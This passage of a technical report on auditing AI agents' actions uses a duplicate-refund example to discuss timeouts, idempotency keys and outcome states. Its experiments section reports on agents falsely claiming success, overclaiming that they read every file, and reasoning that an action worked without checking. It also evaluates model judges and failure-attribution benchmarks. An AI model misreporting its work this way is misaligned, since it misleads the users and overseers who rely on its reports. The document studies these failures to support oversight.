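The phase markers that Nian and colleagues suggest would do the same for steps within a run, such as approvals. If the runtime writes "approval check started" and "approval check ended, none requested", the auditor knows that the check ran and found no request. A start marker without an end marker suggests that the check was interrupted. The auditor still has to rely on the runtime to write accurate markers.

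An independent recorder protects better against both omissions and false entries. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose an auditing service, separate from the user, the agent and the tool, that signs the records and registers them with a transparency log. They also describe a cheaper arrangement in which two cooperating agents send each other copies of their records. This requires more trust because each company operates its own store, but neither can secretly change a record that the other has already received.

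Comparing independent records tests whether they are complete. The shop can ask the payment company for every request made with its key on the day in question and compare that list with the gateway's log. The third refund would appear in the payment company's list but not in the gateway's log, so an auditor would know that the refund happened and that something had bypassed the gateway. A call that appears only in the gateway's log could mean a network failure or a missing entry at the payment company.

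This comparison has limits that no format can remove. Kühlewind and Birkholz state that their architecture doesn't cover a service that refuses to record what happened, or collusion between all the parties. The comparison also works best for actions that end at an outside company. When an agent deletes a file on the shop's own server, there may be no second party with a record of it.

For such cases, Bindschaedler and colleagues propose, as future work, running the gateway in protected hardware that can prove which program it is executing. An outsider could then check that the gateway was the unmodified published version. That would make the recording harder to switch off, but it wouldn't reveal a route around the gateway that the shop had left open.

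### Whether blocking matters more

An audit chain records actions that have already happened. It can't restore a deleted database, so a company with a limited budget might prefer to spend the money on preventing bad actions.

Nian and colleagues reply that blocking doesn't remove the need for records. Someone may have to explain why the system blocked an action, what happened after it allowed one, and who overrode it. They also argue that blocking and recording don't compete much, because a program that checks each call before it runs can record the call at the same time. Their checker, Aegis, blocked all 48 attacks in a test while producing signed, hash-chained records. The attacks were curated, so Aegis may not do as well against attacks designed to get past it.

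The reply is convincing for most actions but less so for the worst ones. If an agent can wipe a company's only backup, the company should first write a rule that prevents this, because the rule is worth more than any record of the loss. But a rule can block only what somebody thought to prohibit. Both refund calls for order 8841 came from a permitted agent with the correct order number and amount, so a gateway that judged each call separately would have let both through.

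A rule against duplicate refunds might have stopped the second call, but the gateway would need a record of the first call to apply it. The gateway would also need to know whether the first refund had gone through, which was unclear after the timeout. If that refund had failed, blocking the retry would have left the customer without the money.

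## Why outcomes are hard to record

The payment company's ledger shows how many refunds it made for order 8841:

```
10:02:15  refund=R1  order=8841  amount=240 USD  request=P1
10:02:45  refund=R2  order=8841  amount=240 USD  request=P2
          total refunded: 480 USD
```

The company made the first refund one second after the request arrived, but its reply never reached the shop.

| Record | What it contains | Accurate? |
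|---|---|---|
| Gateway's log | Two calls allowed | Yes, but it doesn't cover the payment |
| Runtime's trace | One call timed out, one succeeded | Yes |
| Model provider's log | The model's inputs and outputs | Yes, including the exact words of a false report |
| Payment company's request log | Two requests arrived; the first caller disconnected | Yes |
| Payment company's ledger | Two refunds, 480 dollars | Yes, and only this record gives the number of refunds |
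| Model's reasoning | The first refund did not go through | No |
| Agent's report | One refund | No |

All five logs were accurate. Both false statements came from the model, which had inferred from a missing reply that nothing had happened. An auditor could have verified every hash and signature in the shop's own records without learning whether the company had paid $240 or $480.

### Lost requests and lost replies

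When the first call timed out at 10:02:44, the runtime could not determine whether the first refund had been made. The request might never have reached the payment company. The company might have made the refund, but its reply might have been lost. Or the company might still have been processing the request. In each case, the runtime would have sent a request and received nothing for 30 seconds, so a more detailed trace would not have shown which of these had happened.

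Engineers have known about this problem for decades. Birrell and Nelson, in *Implementing Remote Procedure Calls* (1984), describe a system they built at Xerox that let a program run a procedure on another computer almost as if it were local. If the call returned normally, the procedure had run exactly once, but if it ended in an error, the procedure had run once or not at all, and "the user is not told which". The user also couldn't tell whether the other computer had crashed or the network had failed.

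Their system set no time limit on a call. The caller sent occasional probes and kept waiting as long as the other computer answered them. The shop's runtime stops waiting after 30 seconds, so a slow refund can go through after the runtime has recorded an error.

Sending more messages doesn't completely remove the uncertainty, as the two generals problem shows. Two armies must attack a city at the same time, and their generals can communicate only through messengers, whom the enemy may capture. The generals need at least one message to agree on a time. Suppose some plan guarantees a joint attack with the fewest possible messages. The general who sends the last message can't know whether it arrived and so must attack either way. The other general must then attack even if the message doesn't arrive. The plan would therefore work without that message, which contradicts the assumption that it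 used the fewest, so no plan can guarantee a joint attack.

Unlike the generals, the shop doesn't have to act at the same moment as the other party, and the payment company knows whether it made the refund. So although the shop doesn't know the outcome at 10:02:44, it can ask again later, and a single answer is enough.

What a reply means also depends on how the software handles retries. Course slides from the University of Washington compare three designs:

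| Design | If the call reports success | If the call reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| At least once | The action ran one or more times | It may have run, perhaps several times |
| At most once | It ran exactly once | It may have run once |
| Exactly once | It ran exactly once | The call never reports failure |

Birrell and Nelson's system uses the second design. The shop's agent in effect switched to the first when it sent the refund again as a new request. The reply "succeeded" then meant that at least one refund had gone through, so it didn't justify reporting exactly one.

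A reply also covers only what the system sending it can detect. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) gives the example of the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, which returned an acknowledgement for every message it delivered. Applications found these acknowledgements of little use because the receiving computer could still fail before acting on the message. The sender needs the target application itself to reply "I did it" or "I didn't". Similarly, a gateway's record that it forwarded a refund request doesn't show whether the refund was issued.

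### What a wrong guess costs

Suppose a shop's agents request 10,000 refunds of $240 each. They receive correct replies to 9,900 requests, and the other 100 time out. The payment company made 40 of the refunds that timed out but never made the other 60.

| What the shop does with the 100 timeouts | Result |
|---|---|
| Logs them as failures | 40 entries are wrong, and the log omits 9,600 dollars of refunds |
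| Logs them as successes | 60 entries are wrong, and 60 customers are owed 14,400 dollars |
| Retries them all as new requests, and every retry succeeds | 40 customers receive 480 dollars each, so the shop pays 9,600 dollars twice |
| Logs them as unknown | No entry is wrong, but someone has to look up 100 refunds |

In the third case, a log that keeps only the final reply for each refund shows 10,000 refunds worth 2,400,000 dollars, while the ledger shows 10,040 worth 2,409,600 dollars. The log is correct for 99.6 per cent of customers, so a random sample of 100 would contain none of the errors about two times in three. An auditor who checked only the timeouts would find errors in 40 per cent of them.

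The shop can't tell in advance which guess will cost it the least money, because its logs don't show how many timeouts came from each cause. If most came from a slow payment company, most of the refunds have probably gone through, but if most came from a broken connection at the shop, most of the requests probably never left.

### Idempotency keys

An action is idempotent if repeating it has the same effect as doing it once, which makes it safe to repeat. Setting an order's status to "refunded" is an example. Lampson (1993) notes that messages with idempotent effects are rare. Issuing a refund isn't idempotent, but a payment company can make retries safe with an idempotency key, a unique value that the caller attaches to a request and to any retry of it.

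With a key, the two calls for order 8841 would have gone differently:

```
10:02:14  refund order=8841 amount=240  key=K1   company makes refund R1; reply lost
10:02:45  refund order=8841 amount=240  key=K1   company finds K1 and returns the result for R1
```

The customer would have received 240 dollars, and the agent's report would have been true. In the example of 10,000 refunds, the company would have returned saved results for 40 of the retries and made the other 60 refunds for the first time.

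*The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2025) describes how a service should handle such keys. The service should return a conflict error if a retry arrives while the original request is still in progress. It should also return an error if the caller reuses a key with different contents, such as a refund of 2,400 dollars instead of 240. An auditor can also use the key to link the runtime's call to the payment company's entry, because the key appears in both companies' requests.

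The key works only if both attempts carry it. A retry rule inside the refund function can easily reuse the key. But the model's second refund call had a new identifier, B2 instead of A1. A runtime that built its keys from call identifiers would have sent two different keys, and the company would have made two refunds. More generally, Saltzer and colleagues explain that an application's retry looks like a new message to the network below, so only the application can recognise it as a duplicate.

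The shop could instead build the key from the employee's request and the order number, so both calls would share a key. But if an employee asked for two separate 240-dollar refunds on the same order, the payment company would make only one. Someone has to decide what counts as the same action, and the payment company can't infer that from the requests.

Keys also expire. According to its page *Idempotent requests*, the payment company Stripe can delete keys once they are 24 hours old. A request that reuses a deleted key counts as new. *Idempotency* (2024), by the payment company Checkout.com, gives 24 hours as the default for live payments, including refunds. Lead Bank keeps keys for 48 hours, and Plane, a payroll company, may expire them after 30 days. An agent that stalls on Friday and resumes on Monday could therefore repeat a payment at Stripe, Checkout.com or Lead Bank even if it uses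 the right key.

Some services ignore keys. Jena and Dalal warn that a caller can't assume a service will respect a key unless it knows the service's rules. Their draft, which expired in April 2026 without becoming a standard, lists several names for the field, such as PayPal's "PayPal-Request-Id". Lead Bank may run an operation again after certain errors, even with the same key. A key protects only the request that carries it, so it wouldn't stop an agent from reacting to a timeout by giving the customer store credit instead.

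### States that a record should distinguish

If a log allows only "success" and "failure", neither is correct for the first refund. A more useful log would distinguish at least eight states.

| State | Meaning | Best source | First refund for order 8841 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The model has written the tool call | Runtime or model provider | 10:02:11 |
| Authorised | A system has allowed the call | Gateway or authorisation server | 10:02:14 |
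| Sent | The runtime has passed the call on | Runtime | 10:02:14 |
| Acknowledged | The receiving system has replied | Runtime | Never |
| In effect | The change has taken place | Payment company's ledger | 10:02:15 |
| Verified | Someone has compared the change with the request | Whoever made the comparison | When the shop reads the ledger |
| Reversed | A later action has compensated for it | Payment company's ledger | Not yet |
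| Unknown | The runtime sent the call and has no conclusive answer | Runtime | From 10:02:44 until the shop reads the ledger |

An action doesn't have to pass through these states in order, and it can be in two at once. The first refund was in effect in the payment company's system without an acknowledgement, and it was also unknown because the shop couldn't tell whether it had gone through. Each entry should therefore include who established the state and when.

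When the shop learns that the first refund went through, it should add an entry rather than replace "unknown" with "in effect", because an auditor judging the decision to retry needs to know what information the agent had at 10:02:44. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) traces this practice to bookkeeping on clay tablets and paper, in which accountants never altered the books. They marked an error and added a compensating entry, so the books remained a complete history of the business.

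Gray defines a transaction as a group of actions that either all take effect or leave no effect. Once a transaction has taken effect, only a further, compensating transaction can change the result. If a customer who was mistakenly refunded twice agrees to pay back the extra 240 dollars, the ledger will contain two refunds and one repayment. The net amount will be right, and an auditor who checks only that amount will miss the mistake.

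Some actions cannot be undone. Gray calls these actions "real" and gives dispensing cash as an example. An agent that emails a confidential document to the wrong address can send a second email apologizing and asking the recipient to delete it, but the recipient has still received the document. Marking the first email "reversed" would be misleading, so the record should link the two emails and still show the first as in effect.

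### Unfinished and partial work

A service's reply can be accurate but arrive before the outcome is known. Many services accept a request, queue it and do the work later. The payment company might accept a refund at 10:02 and reject it the next morning because the customer has closed the card account. By then the agent has finished its run and reported success. If the trace of that run is the only record, the rejection will go unrecorded unless the shop has a separate process that receives later updates and matches them to the original call.

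Saltzer and colleagues consider a design in which the receiving computer, when it accepts a message, also takes responsibility for making sure the application acts on it. This can replace a final acknowledgement for some applications. It doesn't work where the application may refuse the request, as a payment company may, because the sender still needs to be told about the refusal.

Even an entry in the ledger may come before the outcome the customer cares about. The ledger shows that the payment company has issued the money, but the customer's bank may take days to credit it. A scheduled email or a change to next month's prices also takes effect some time after the request, and someone can still cancel it before then. Records of these actions need both the time of the request and the time the change takes effect.

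A task can also stop halfway. Saltzer and colleagues list among the risks of a file transfer that a computer may crash after doing "an unknown amount (perhaps all)" of the work. Within one database, Gray's transactions undo the completed steps if a task fails partway. But an agent's task often involves several companies' systems. If an agent has to refund an order, return the item to stock and email the customer, a failure right after the refund leaves no matching change in the stock records.

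A method called two-phase commit extends the all-or-nothing rule to several systems. A coordinator first checks whether every system is ready to make its change, and instructs them to proceed only if all are. Every system has to support the method, and an outside payment company may have no reason to let a shop's agent coordinate its ledger. Without that support, the shop has to record the outcome of each step separately. Similarly, if a clean-up script was supposed to delete 300 files and stopped after 180, the record needs an outcome for each file, because the owner can't work out which 120 remain from a single "success" or "failure".

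### Reading the state back

The most direct way to verify an outcome is to look at the system the agent changed. Saltzer and colleagues show how this works for copying a file from computer A to computer B. B writes the file to its disk, reads it back and calculates a checksum, a short value that will almost certainly differ if any of the data has changed. B sends the checksum to A, which compares it with the original file's checksum. The program treats the transfer as complete only if the two match.

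Successful checks at every step can't replace this final one, as a case at MIT illustrates. Gateways connected several local networks, and the system verified a checksum on each hop. Programmers assumed this made the whole transfer reliable. However, one gateway had a fault that swapped two neighbouring bytes about once in every million bytes it copied within its own memory, where no checksum applied. The fault gradually corrupted the source files of an operating system, and their owners had to compare them by hand with old printed listings.

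For order 8841, the equivalent check would be to ask the payment company for all refunds on the order before retrying. At 10:02:44 the answer would have included R1, and the agent could have stopped. The check takes one extra call, which seems worthwhile after any payment timeout.

However, an empty answer would have been weaker evidence than a positive one. Large services keep several copies of their data, and a change made in one copy can take time to reach the others. The shop's question might have gone to a copy that didn't have R1 yet, or the first request might still have been waiting in a queue. Waiting and asking again makes a wrong answer less likely, but the shop can rule one out only if the company guarantees limits on how far its copies can lag and how long a request can remain pending. Otherwise, it is safer to leave the state as "unknown" and retry with the same idempotency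 key.

A positive answer can mislead too, if other people are using the system. Suppose the agent's request never arrived and a colleague refunded the order by hand at 10:02:30. The agent would find a refund of 240 dollars and might conclude that its own call had worked. The customer would have the right amount, but the record would attribute the refund to the agent. Conversely, if an agent changes a price to 20 dollars and an employee changes it to 25 a moment later, the check will find 25 and report that the agent's change failed.

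Both errors become less likely if the check looks for the particular action instead of the current value. The shop can search for the refund with key K1 if the company stores the key with the refund and returns it. Systems that keep old versions make this easier. Gray describes proposals in which each item keeps its past values and the period when each was current, so a reader can see what the books looked like at the end of the year. With this history, the price of 20 dollars would still be visible after the employee's change. SWALLOW, a storage system that Saltzer and colleagues discuss, requires each write to name an object and a version, which is enough to detect a duplicate write.

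It also matters whether the model or ordinary code makes the check. If the model decides whether to look at the ledger and then summarises what it found, the summary is another report by the agent, and agents have falsely reported success in experiments and in real incidents. Ordinary code can make the same query after every timeout and store the company's answer unchanged.

### Outcomes that no log contains

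Suppose the employee misread the customer's email and the refund should have been for order 8814. The request, both calls and the ledger would all show order 8841, so any check that compared them would find no mismatch. The refund would have gone to the wrong customer, and no system would have recorded an error.

Gray estimated in 1981 that at least one transaction in 100 would fail because of a data-entry or authorisation error. This estimate covers errors that the system catches, for instance by checking whether an account number exists. Checks of this kind don't catch a valid order number that belongs to someone else.

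Other outcomes depend on judgement. A log can show that an agent changed a program and the tests passed, but not whether the change solved the user's problem. It can show that an email reached a mailbox, but not whether the recipient understood it. An agent might delete 300 files exactly as instructed, and only a person who needed one of them would know that the instruction was a mistake.

Saltzer and colleagues warn that designers must identify the right end points carefully (quoted in a UT Austin course handout, 2025). At MIT, the final check fell to the owners of the source files, who knew what the files should contain and had old listings to check them against. For a refund, the payment company can confirm what it paid, and the customer can confirm what arrived in the bank account. The employee or the customer has to confirm that it was the right order, and a manager has to judge whether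 the refund followed the shop's policy. The record can store each judgement with the name of the person who made it and the evidence they had.

The shop can't rely on customers to report wrong outcomes. In the example of 10,000 refunds, a shop that never retried would probably hear from many of the 60 customers who received nothing, but one that retried every timeout as a new request might hear from very few of the 40 it had paid twice.

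## Experiments on agents' reports and on reading their logs

Researchers usually measure how often agents' reports are false by building a simulated business, where they know the right outcome and can read the final state directly. In *τ-bench* (2024), an early example, a language model plays a customer who asks an agent for help, for instance with returning an item. The agent can read and change the shop's database only through tool calls. Afterwards, a program compares the final database with the correct one and checks the agent's messages for facts the customer needed. In one task, the agent succeeds only if it returns a particular item, changes nothing else in the database, and includes the amounts 54.04 and 41.64 in its messages.

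### False reports of success

τ-bench scores whether the agent completed the task, but not whether it told the customer the truth about it. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured this with 9,876 published runs of the benchmark's successor, τ²-bench. The runs came from eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and covered airline, retail and telecom customer service.

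The final state was wrong in 1,730 runs. In 616 of these (36 per cent), the agent's last message still claimed a completed action. In 753, the agent admitted that it couldn't finish or passed the customer to a person, and the remaining 361 were unclear. If every successful run ended in a report of success, about 7 per cent of all reports of success were false, or about 12 per cent for airline and retail tasks alone.

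These counts may be slightly too high. A program sorted the agents' last messages by wording, such as "successfully" or "has been". A run fails if any part of the final state is wrong, so an agent that made one refund, reported it truthfully and forgot a second request could count as a false success. In a sample of 200 failed runs, human labels matched the program's 91.5 per cent of the time.

The share of failures that ended in a false claim ranged from 13 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 79 per cent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. Although Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview is a reasoning model, it tended to reason that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. The model in the refund example made a similar mistake when it inferred from a timeout that the first refund had failed.

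The share of failures involving false claims also varied by task. False claims accounted for 45 to 48 per cent of failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3 per cent in telecom, where the simulated customer can check the state independently. Advani suggests that this check may discourage false claims, but treats the idea as a hypothesis because it rests on one type of task and 15 false claims.

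Advani also examined AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated email, payment and shopping apps. Agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish, so nobody has to interpret their wording. Of 1,879 failed runs with such an entry, 75.8 per cent recorded "success". Advani left out two agent designs that always record success. The models were older, including GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.

Agents can also fail to report a success. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tested agents that navigate an environment and interact with objects in it. InternVL3.5-38B reached its goal in 399 runs but never reported completion in 201 of them, where it mostly kept moving around. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to report a success only four times. Some models also reported success before making any progress. The test couldn't show whether they had misjudged the situation or used the report to end the run.

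### Claims about the agent's own work

An agent's report can also be false about what the agent did, whatever the outcome. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review collections of files, such as the code of a billing service or a set of mathematical proofs, and compared each agent's report with its transcript. The execution record is enough to check claims about which files an agent read, because a file's contents can reach the model only through a tool call.

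The test covered twelve models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-sol, Grok-4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The eight proprietary models ran in their makers' commercial command-line products. The researchers counted a file as read if the agent had received even one line found only in that file. Even so, agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs, or 67.9 per cent.

| What the agent reported after an incomplete review | Runs | Share |
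|---|---|---|
| It had read everything | 409 | 52.8% |
| Nothing about the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
| The review was incomplete | 152 | 19.6% |

Smyth and colleagues call the first two groups misleading. Together, these groups make up 80.4 per cent of the incomplete reviews. That share ranged from 59 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6-luna.

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58 per cent of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed more, 77 per cent, but their readers knew that someone should look again.

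In a separate experiment with six of the models, the researchers required agents to delegate parts of the review to other agents. This increased the number of complete reviews, but 83 to 100 per cent of the incomplete ones were still misleading, depending on the model.

One possible explanation is that training rewards reports that look successful, because the grader can't always tell whether the agent did the work. Smyth and colleagues didn't test this, but they point out that OpenAI had trained an earlier model on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models, released later, were still misleading in 93.6 per cent of their incomplete reviews.

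### Using these rates outside the laboratory

Most of these percentages are shares of failed or incomplete runs, and none estimates how often a deployed agent's report is false. That rate also depends on how often the agent fails. An agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks and always conceals the failure produces fewer false reports than one that fails once in 10 tasks and conceals half of its failures.

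The choice of tasks also matters. Smyth and colleagues built large, complicated file collections partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They used only five scenarios and developed them mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between companies.

The two main studies also rank models differently on honesty. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate of false claims in Advani's customer-service tasks, whereas the three GPT-5.6 models had the highest rates in the file reviews. Both rankings could be right, because the studies used different models and tasks. But a shop can't assume that a model's rate in file reviews will be the same when it handles refunds.

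Data from real use are harder to interpret. Smyth and colleagues cite an analysis by Tang and colleagues of 20,574 coding sessions, in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58 per cent of the episodes of misaligned behaviour. Because the percentage is of episodes, it doesn't show what share of sessions contained an inaccurate self-report.

The laboratory results show that current models can give false reports without anyone pressing them to lie, and even when their input already contains tool results that contradict the report. This is a good reason to check reports of consequential actions. A real shop has no reference copy showing the correct state of its whole database, but it can check a reported refund against the payment company's ledger.

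A correct final state doesn't prove that the agent followed the rules either. Advani cites work by Cao and colleagues, who found procedural violations in 27 to 78 per cent of the runs that τ-bench had scored as successes. An agent that refunded the right amount without the manager's approval would pass a comparison with the ledger, so an auditor would still need the execution and access records.

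### Models as judges of success

Companies with thousands of runs a day may want a language model to read the transcripts and flag false reports. Advani tested five judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, with several prompts. Each judge's score was the probability that it would rate a random false report of success as more suspicious than a random true one, so guessing would score 0.5. No judge scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification.

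Confident language seemed to raise the judges' ratings. They rated runs that ended with a claim of completion as more successful than runs that ended with an admission of failure, regardless of the actual outcome. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored about 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. When each method flagged the most suspicious tenth of runs, the classifier caught 72 per cent of the false successes and the best judge caught 13 per cent.

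The classifier is useful mainly for deciding which runs a person should check first. Half of the runs it flagged were false alarms, and its score fell to about 0.7 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse. The judges were older models, so current models may do better.

Some failures leave few signs in the transcript. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) explains that an omission barely changes the structure of a run, because it looks like ordinary text and tool use. For example, an agent that fails to restock a returned item may leave a transcript with no error or repeated step.

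### Finding the step that went wrong

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The task in their benchmark, Who&When, is to identify which agent was responsible for each failure and at which step it made the decisive error.

They define that error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the failed run succeed. Z(τ) is 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and τ^(i,t) is the same run with agent i's mistake at step t corrected. A mistake is decisive if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ^(i,t)) = 0.

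For order 8841, the decisive error would probably be the model's decision at 10:02:44 to send a second refund request. An engineer might instead blame the lack of an idempotency key, because a key would have made the retry harmless. That flaw isn't a step in the run, so a benchmark in which the answer is always a step would miss it.

Three experts labelled the failures by reading the logs and, where necessary, visiting the websites the agents had used. This took them 23 to 31 hours each, or about 27 minutes per failure for all three combined. They were unsure of 15 to 30 per cent of their first labels and settled these by discussion. Their agreed answers are the benchmark's correct answers, so it can't measure how accurate people are at this task.

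The best automated methods in 2025 identified the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases and the right step in 14.2 per cent. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, then among the strongest reasoning models, also performed too poorly to be practical. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) reported similar difficulties with 148 traces that people had annotated with types of error. The best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11 per cent.

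*AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tries to improve on this by checking each step against explicit rules before a model gives a verdict. The program derives the rules from the tool descriptions, the company's policy and the earlier steps. In one example, an agent looks up a product and reports 11 available T-shirt options. The program counts the options in the tool's reply, finds that the agent's number is wrong and records the violation with the evidence. A model, GPT-5 by default, then reads the list of violations and picks the step that caused the failure.

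On average, this improved the accuracy of finding the step by a relative 75 per cent over earlier work, so an accuracy of 20 per cent would rise to 35 per cent. The list of violations may be at least as useful to an auditor as the model's verdict, because a person can check each entry against the trace.

Barke and colleagues tested their method on 170 failed runs, which took 62.5 hours to label by hand, and sorted the causes of failure into nine categories. Misreading a tool's correct output caused between 20.5 and 34.1 per cent of the failures, depending on the source of the runs, while inventing, altering or omitting information caused between 2.6 and 17.8 per cent.

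### Newer models and disputed labels

Current models are better at finding the decisive step. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on the 126 Who&When failures that came from automatically generated agent teams. GPT-5.5 found the decisive step in 45.2 per cent of them, compared with 11.9 per cent for random guessing and 21.1 per cent for the best method without a language model. The sample was too small to show that GPT-5.5 was better than the next three models. In a separate test, repeated runs with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45.2 and 50.0 per cent.

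The rise from 14.2 per cent to about half overstates the progress, because the earlier figure comes from a different mix of prompts and conditions. In another 2026 experiment on Who&When, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, found the step in 25.5 per cent of cases when it read the log one step at a time. The choice of runs and prompts can therefore change the score considerably.

The labels are also open to dispute. In one Who&When run, Barke and colleagues found that the agents had recovered from the labelled error by switching from a web-browsing agent to a file-reading agent. The run became unrecoverable only later, after an error about a file that the agent had made up. Barke and colleagues look for the first failure from which the run doesn't recover, whereas Zhang and colleagues look for the earliest mistake whose correction would have saved the run. Each label could be right under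 its own definition, and a model that chose one would be marked wrong on the other benchmark.

A low score may also result from a poor record rather than from how well the model read it, and Zhao and colleagues point out that the score alone can't show which. Their test limited each step to 1,500 characters, so a model might have missed an error because the relevant text had been cut. *CoLFA* (2026) warns more generally that compressing or filtering logs can remove details an investigator needs.

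*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) provides 380 traces from three agent systems, 220 of them from failed runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), the traces include the input, output and tool interactions for every agent action, along with the agents' configuration. Other researchers can rerun the systems. Few companies keep records this complete, so accuracy on these traces may be higher than an auditor could achieve with an ordinary log.

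High scores can be misleading too. In one CatchBench task, a program looks for unnecessary permissions in an agent's configuration. In one of the task's six data sources, the necessary permission always came first, so a rule that flagged everything after the first entry scored perfectly without reading the permissions' names. Zhao and colleagues found and reported this flaw in their own data. In another collection, failed runs tended to be shorter, so a method could score well by measuring length.

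Most importantly, Who&When and AgentRx contain only runs that failed. Investigators often don't know in advance whether a run failed. For example, nothing in the shop's trace for order 8841 shows that the customer received two refunds. The benchmark in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) is closer to this situation because it includes runs without mistakes, and a model must decide whether there was a mistake before it looks for the first one.

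For now, the step a model picks is best used as a suggestion for where to start reading the log. If the model is right about half the time on known failures, a company shouldn't use its choice alone to decide which agent or supplier has to pay for the damage.

### Recovering authorship without agent names

If the log no longer shows which agent wrote which part of a text, the secret-key marks described earlier can help. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, calculate at each point how well the following passage matches each agent's key:

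```
f(t, a) = (1/w) × [x_t(a) + x_{t+1}(a) + ... + x_{t+w-1}(a)]
```

Here x_j(a) is the match between token j and agent a's key, and w is the length of the passage, normally 64 tokens. A single token is weak evidence, but the average over 64 is more reliable. When the leading agent changes, the method marks a boundary and assigns the text after it to the new leading agent.

The researchers used Llama-3.1-8B to generate conversations between four, five or six agents, which communicated in a chain, a tree or a star. Each condition had 484 conversations. GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 had to guess from unmarked text and attributed fewer than a third of the tokens to the right agent, compared with 82 to 87 per cent when the marks were used.

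Two existing ways of marking text came closer, reaching 74.4 to 84.2 per cent. A statistical method that compared the text with a profile of each agent, without hidden marks, also came closer, reaching 72.9 to 76.6 per cent. Some recovery may therefore be possible without marks if investigators have suitable profiles of the agents.

The much lower figure of 21 to 25 per cent comes from a second experiment, which measured something different. The researchers removed the agents' names from Who&When logs and asked Llama-3.1-8B which agent had caused the failure. With the names intact, the model was right in only 33.1 to 54.2 per cent of cases, so the low figure is partly due to the difficulty of the task.

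Without the marks, the model identified the right agent 4 per cent of the time or less. That result is easy to improve on, because every agent in those logs had the same generic name and the model had almost no way to tell which was the right one. The marks helped less with finding the step, raising accuracy by between about one and four percentage points, depending on how the model read the log.

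The method needs the marks to be in place before an incident, and it relies on the agents' cooperation. Nian and colleagues did not test it against an attacker who removes or forges the marks.

Ordinary editing weakens the signal too. Translating the text into Chinese and back reduced accuracy by more than five percentage points, as did replacing a tenth of the passages with unmarked text. In both tests, the method was given the start and end of each agent's part, so the loss could be larger when it has to detect those boundaries itself.

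The laboratory results show that text can retain evidence of its authors after their names are gone from the log, but not that a company could recover a missing execution record this way. For order 8841, the method could at best confirm that the support agent wrote "one refund". It couldn't recover the two calls to the payment company, because the marks are in the agent's text and the refunds are recorded in the payment company's ledger.

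## What deployed products record and what the law requires

Every method of analyzing a log depends on what someone stored before the incident. Outsiders can rarely inspect the logs of commercial agents, so most of what they know about those logs comes from public documents.

### What thirty products show their users

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Twelve were chat products such as ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code, five worked mainly in a web browser, and thirteen were platforms on which businesses build agents for their own work. Among other things, the index records how much of its activity each product lets people see.

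| What the product offers | Agents |
|---|---|
| A detailed trace of actions, with visible reasoning | 10 of 30 |
| Summarised reasoning, without detailed tool traces | 6 of 30 |
| No usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches a limit | 12 of 30 |

The last row covers usage monitoring, so it may overlap with the others. For many of the business platforms, public documents didn't show whether customers can monitor individual runs.

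The records a company stores can differ from what its product displays. A chat product that shows only a summary may keep the full transcript on its servers, and a detailed trace may disappear when the user closes the window. The researchers did not test the agents, and only four of the 30 companies sent substantive comments on their entries. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, the data are a snapshot of 31 December 2025, so some products have probably changed since. The table is therefore better evidence of what a customer could find out before buying an agent than of what an investigator could obtain afterwards.

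The Index also covers how agents identify themselves to websites, which affects what the sites' logs show. Seven of the 30 agents publish a stable name and network addresses that let a site recognise them. Six present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection, so their orders would look like a person's in a shop's log. Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because its browser agent, Comet, did not identify itself. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically. A site can check the signature to confirm that a request came from that product, but it would need more information to link the request to a particular run.

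Three command-line agents ask for approval before they edit files or run commands, and four browser agents ask before other risky steps, such as logins and payments. These products could record the person's decision each time, but the Index doesn't count how many do.

### Monitoring tools and open-source projects

Deployers can also add their own recorder. Nian and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by Dong and colleagues of 17 tools for monitoring agents. Dong and colleagues warned that "trace links and interactions between different steps may have been missed" and offered no way to assign responsibility or protect the record against changes.

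That survey is now out of date because the tools have changed quickly. *A Survey on AgentOps* (2025) and *Agent System Operations* (2026) both describe tools that collect measurements, logs and traces. Many of these tools also help developers manage test data, compare experiments and improve prompts. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes Langfuse, Opik and MLflow as products for tracing and evaluating agents. Deployers can therefore obtain recording tools, but these are mostly developers' tools. A list of available products also doesn't show how many deployers use one, or how many have set it to record tool arguments.

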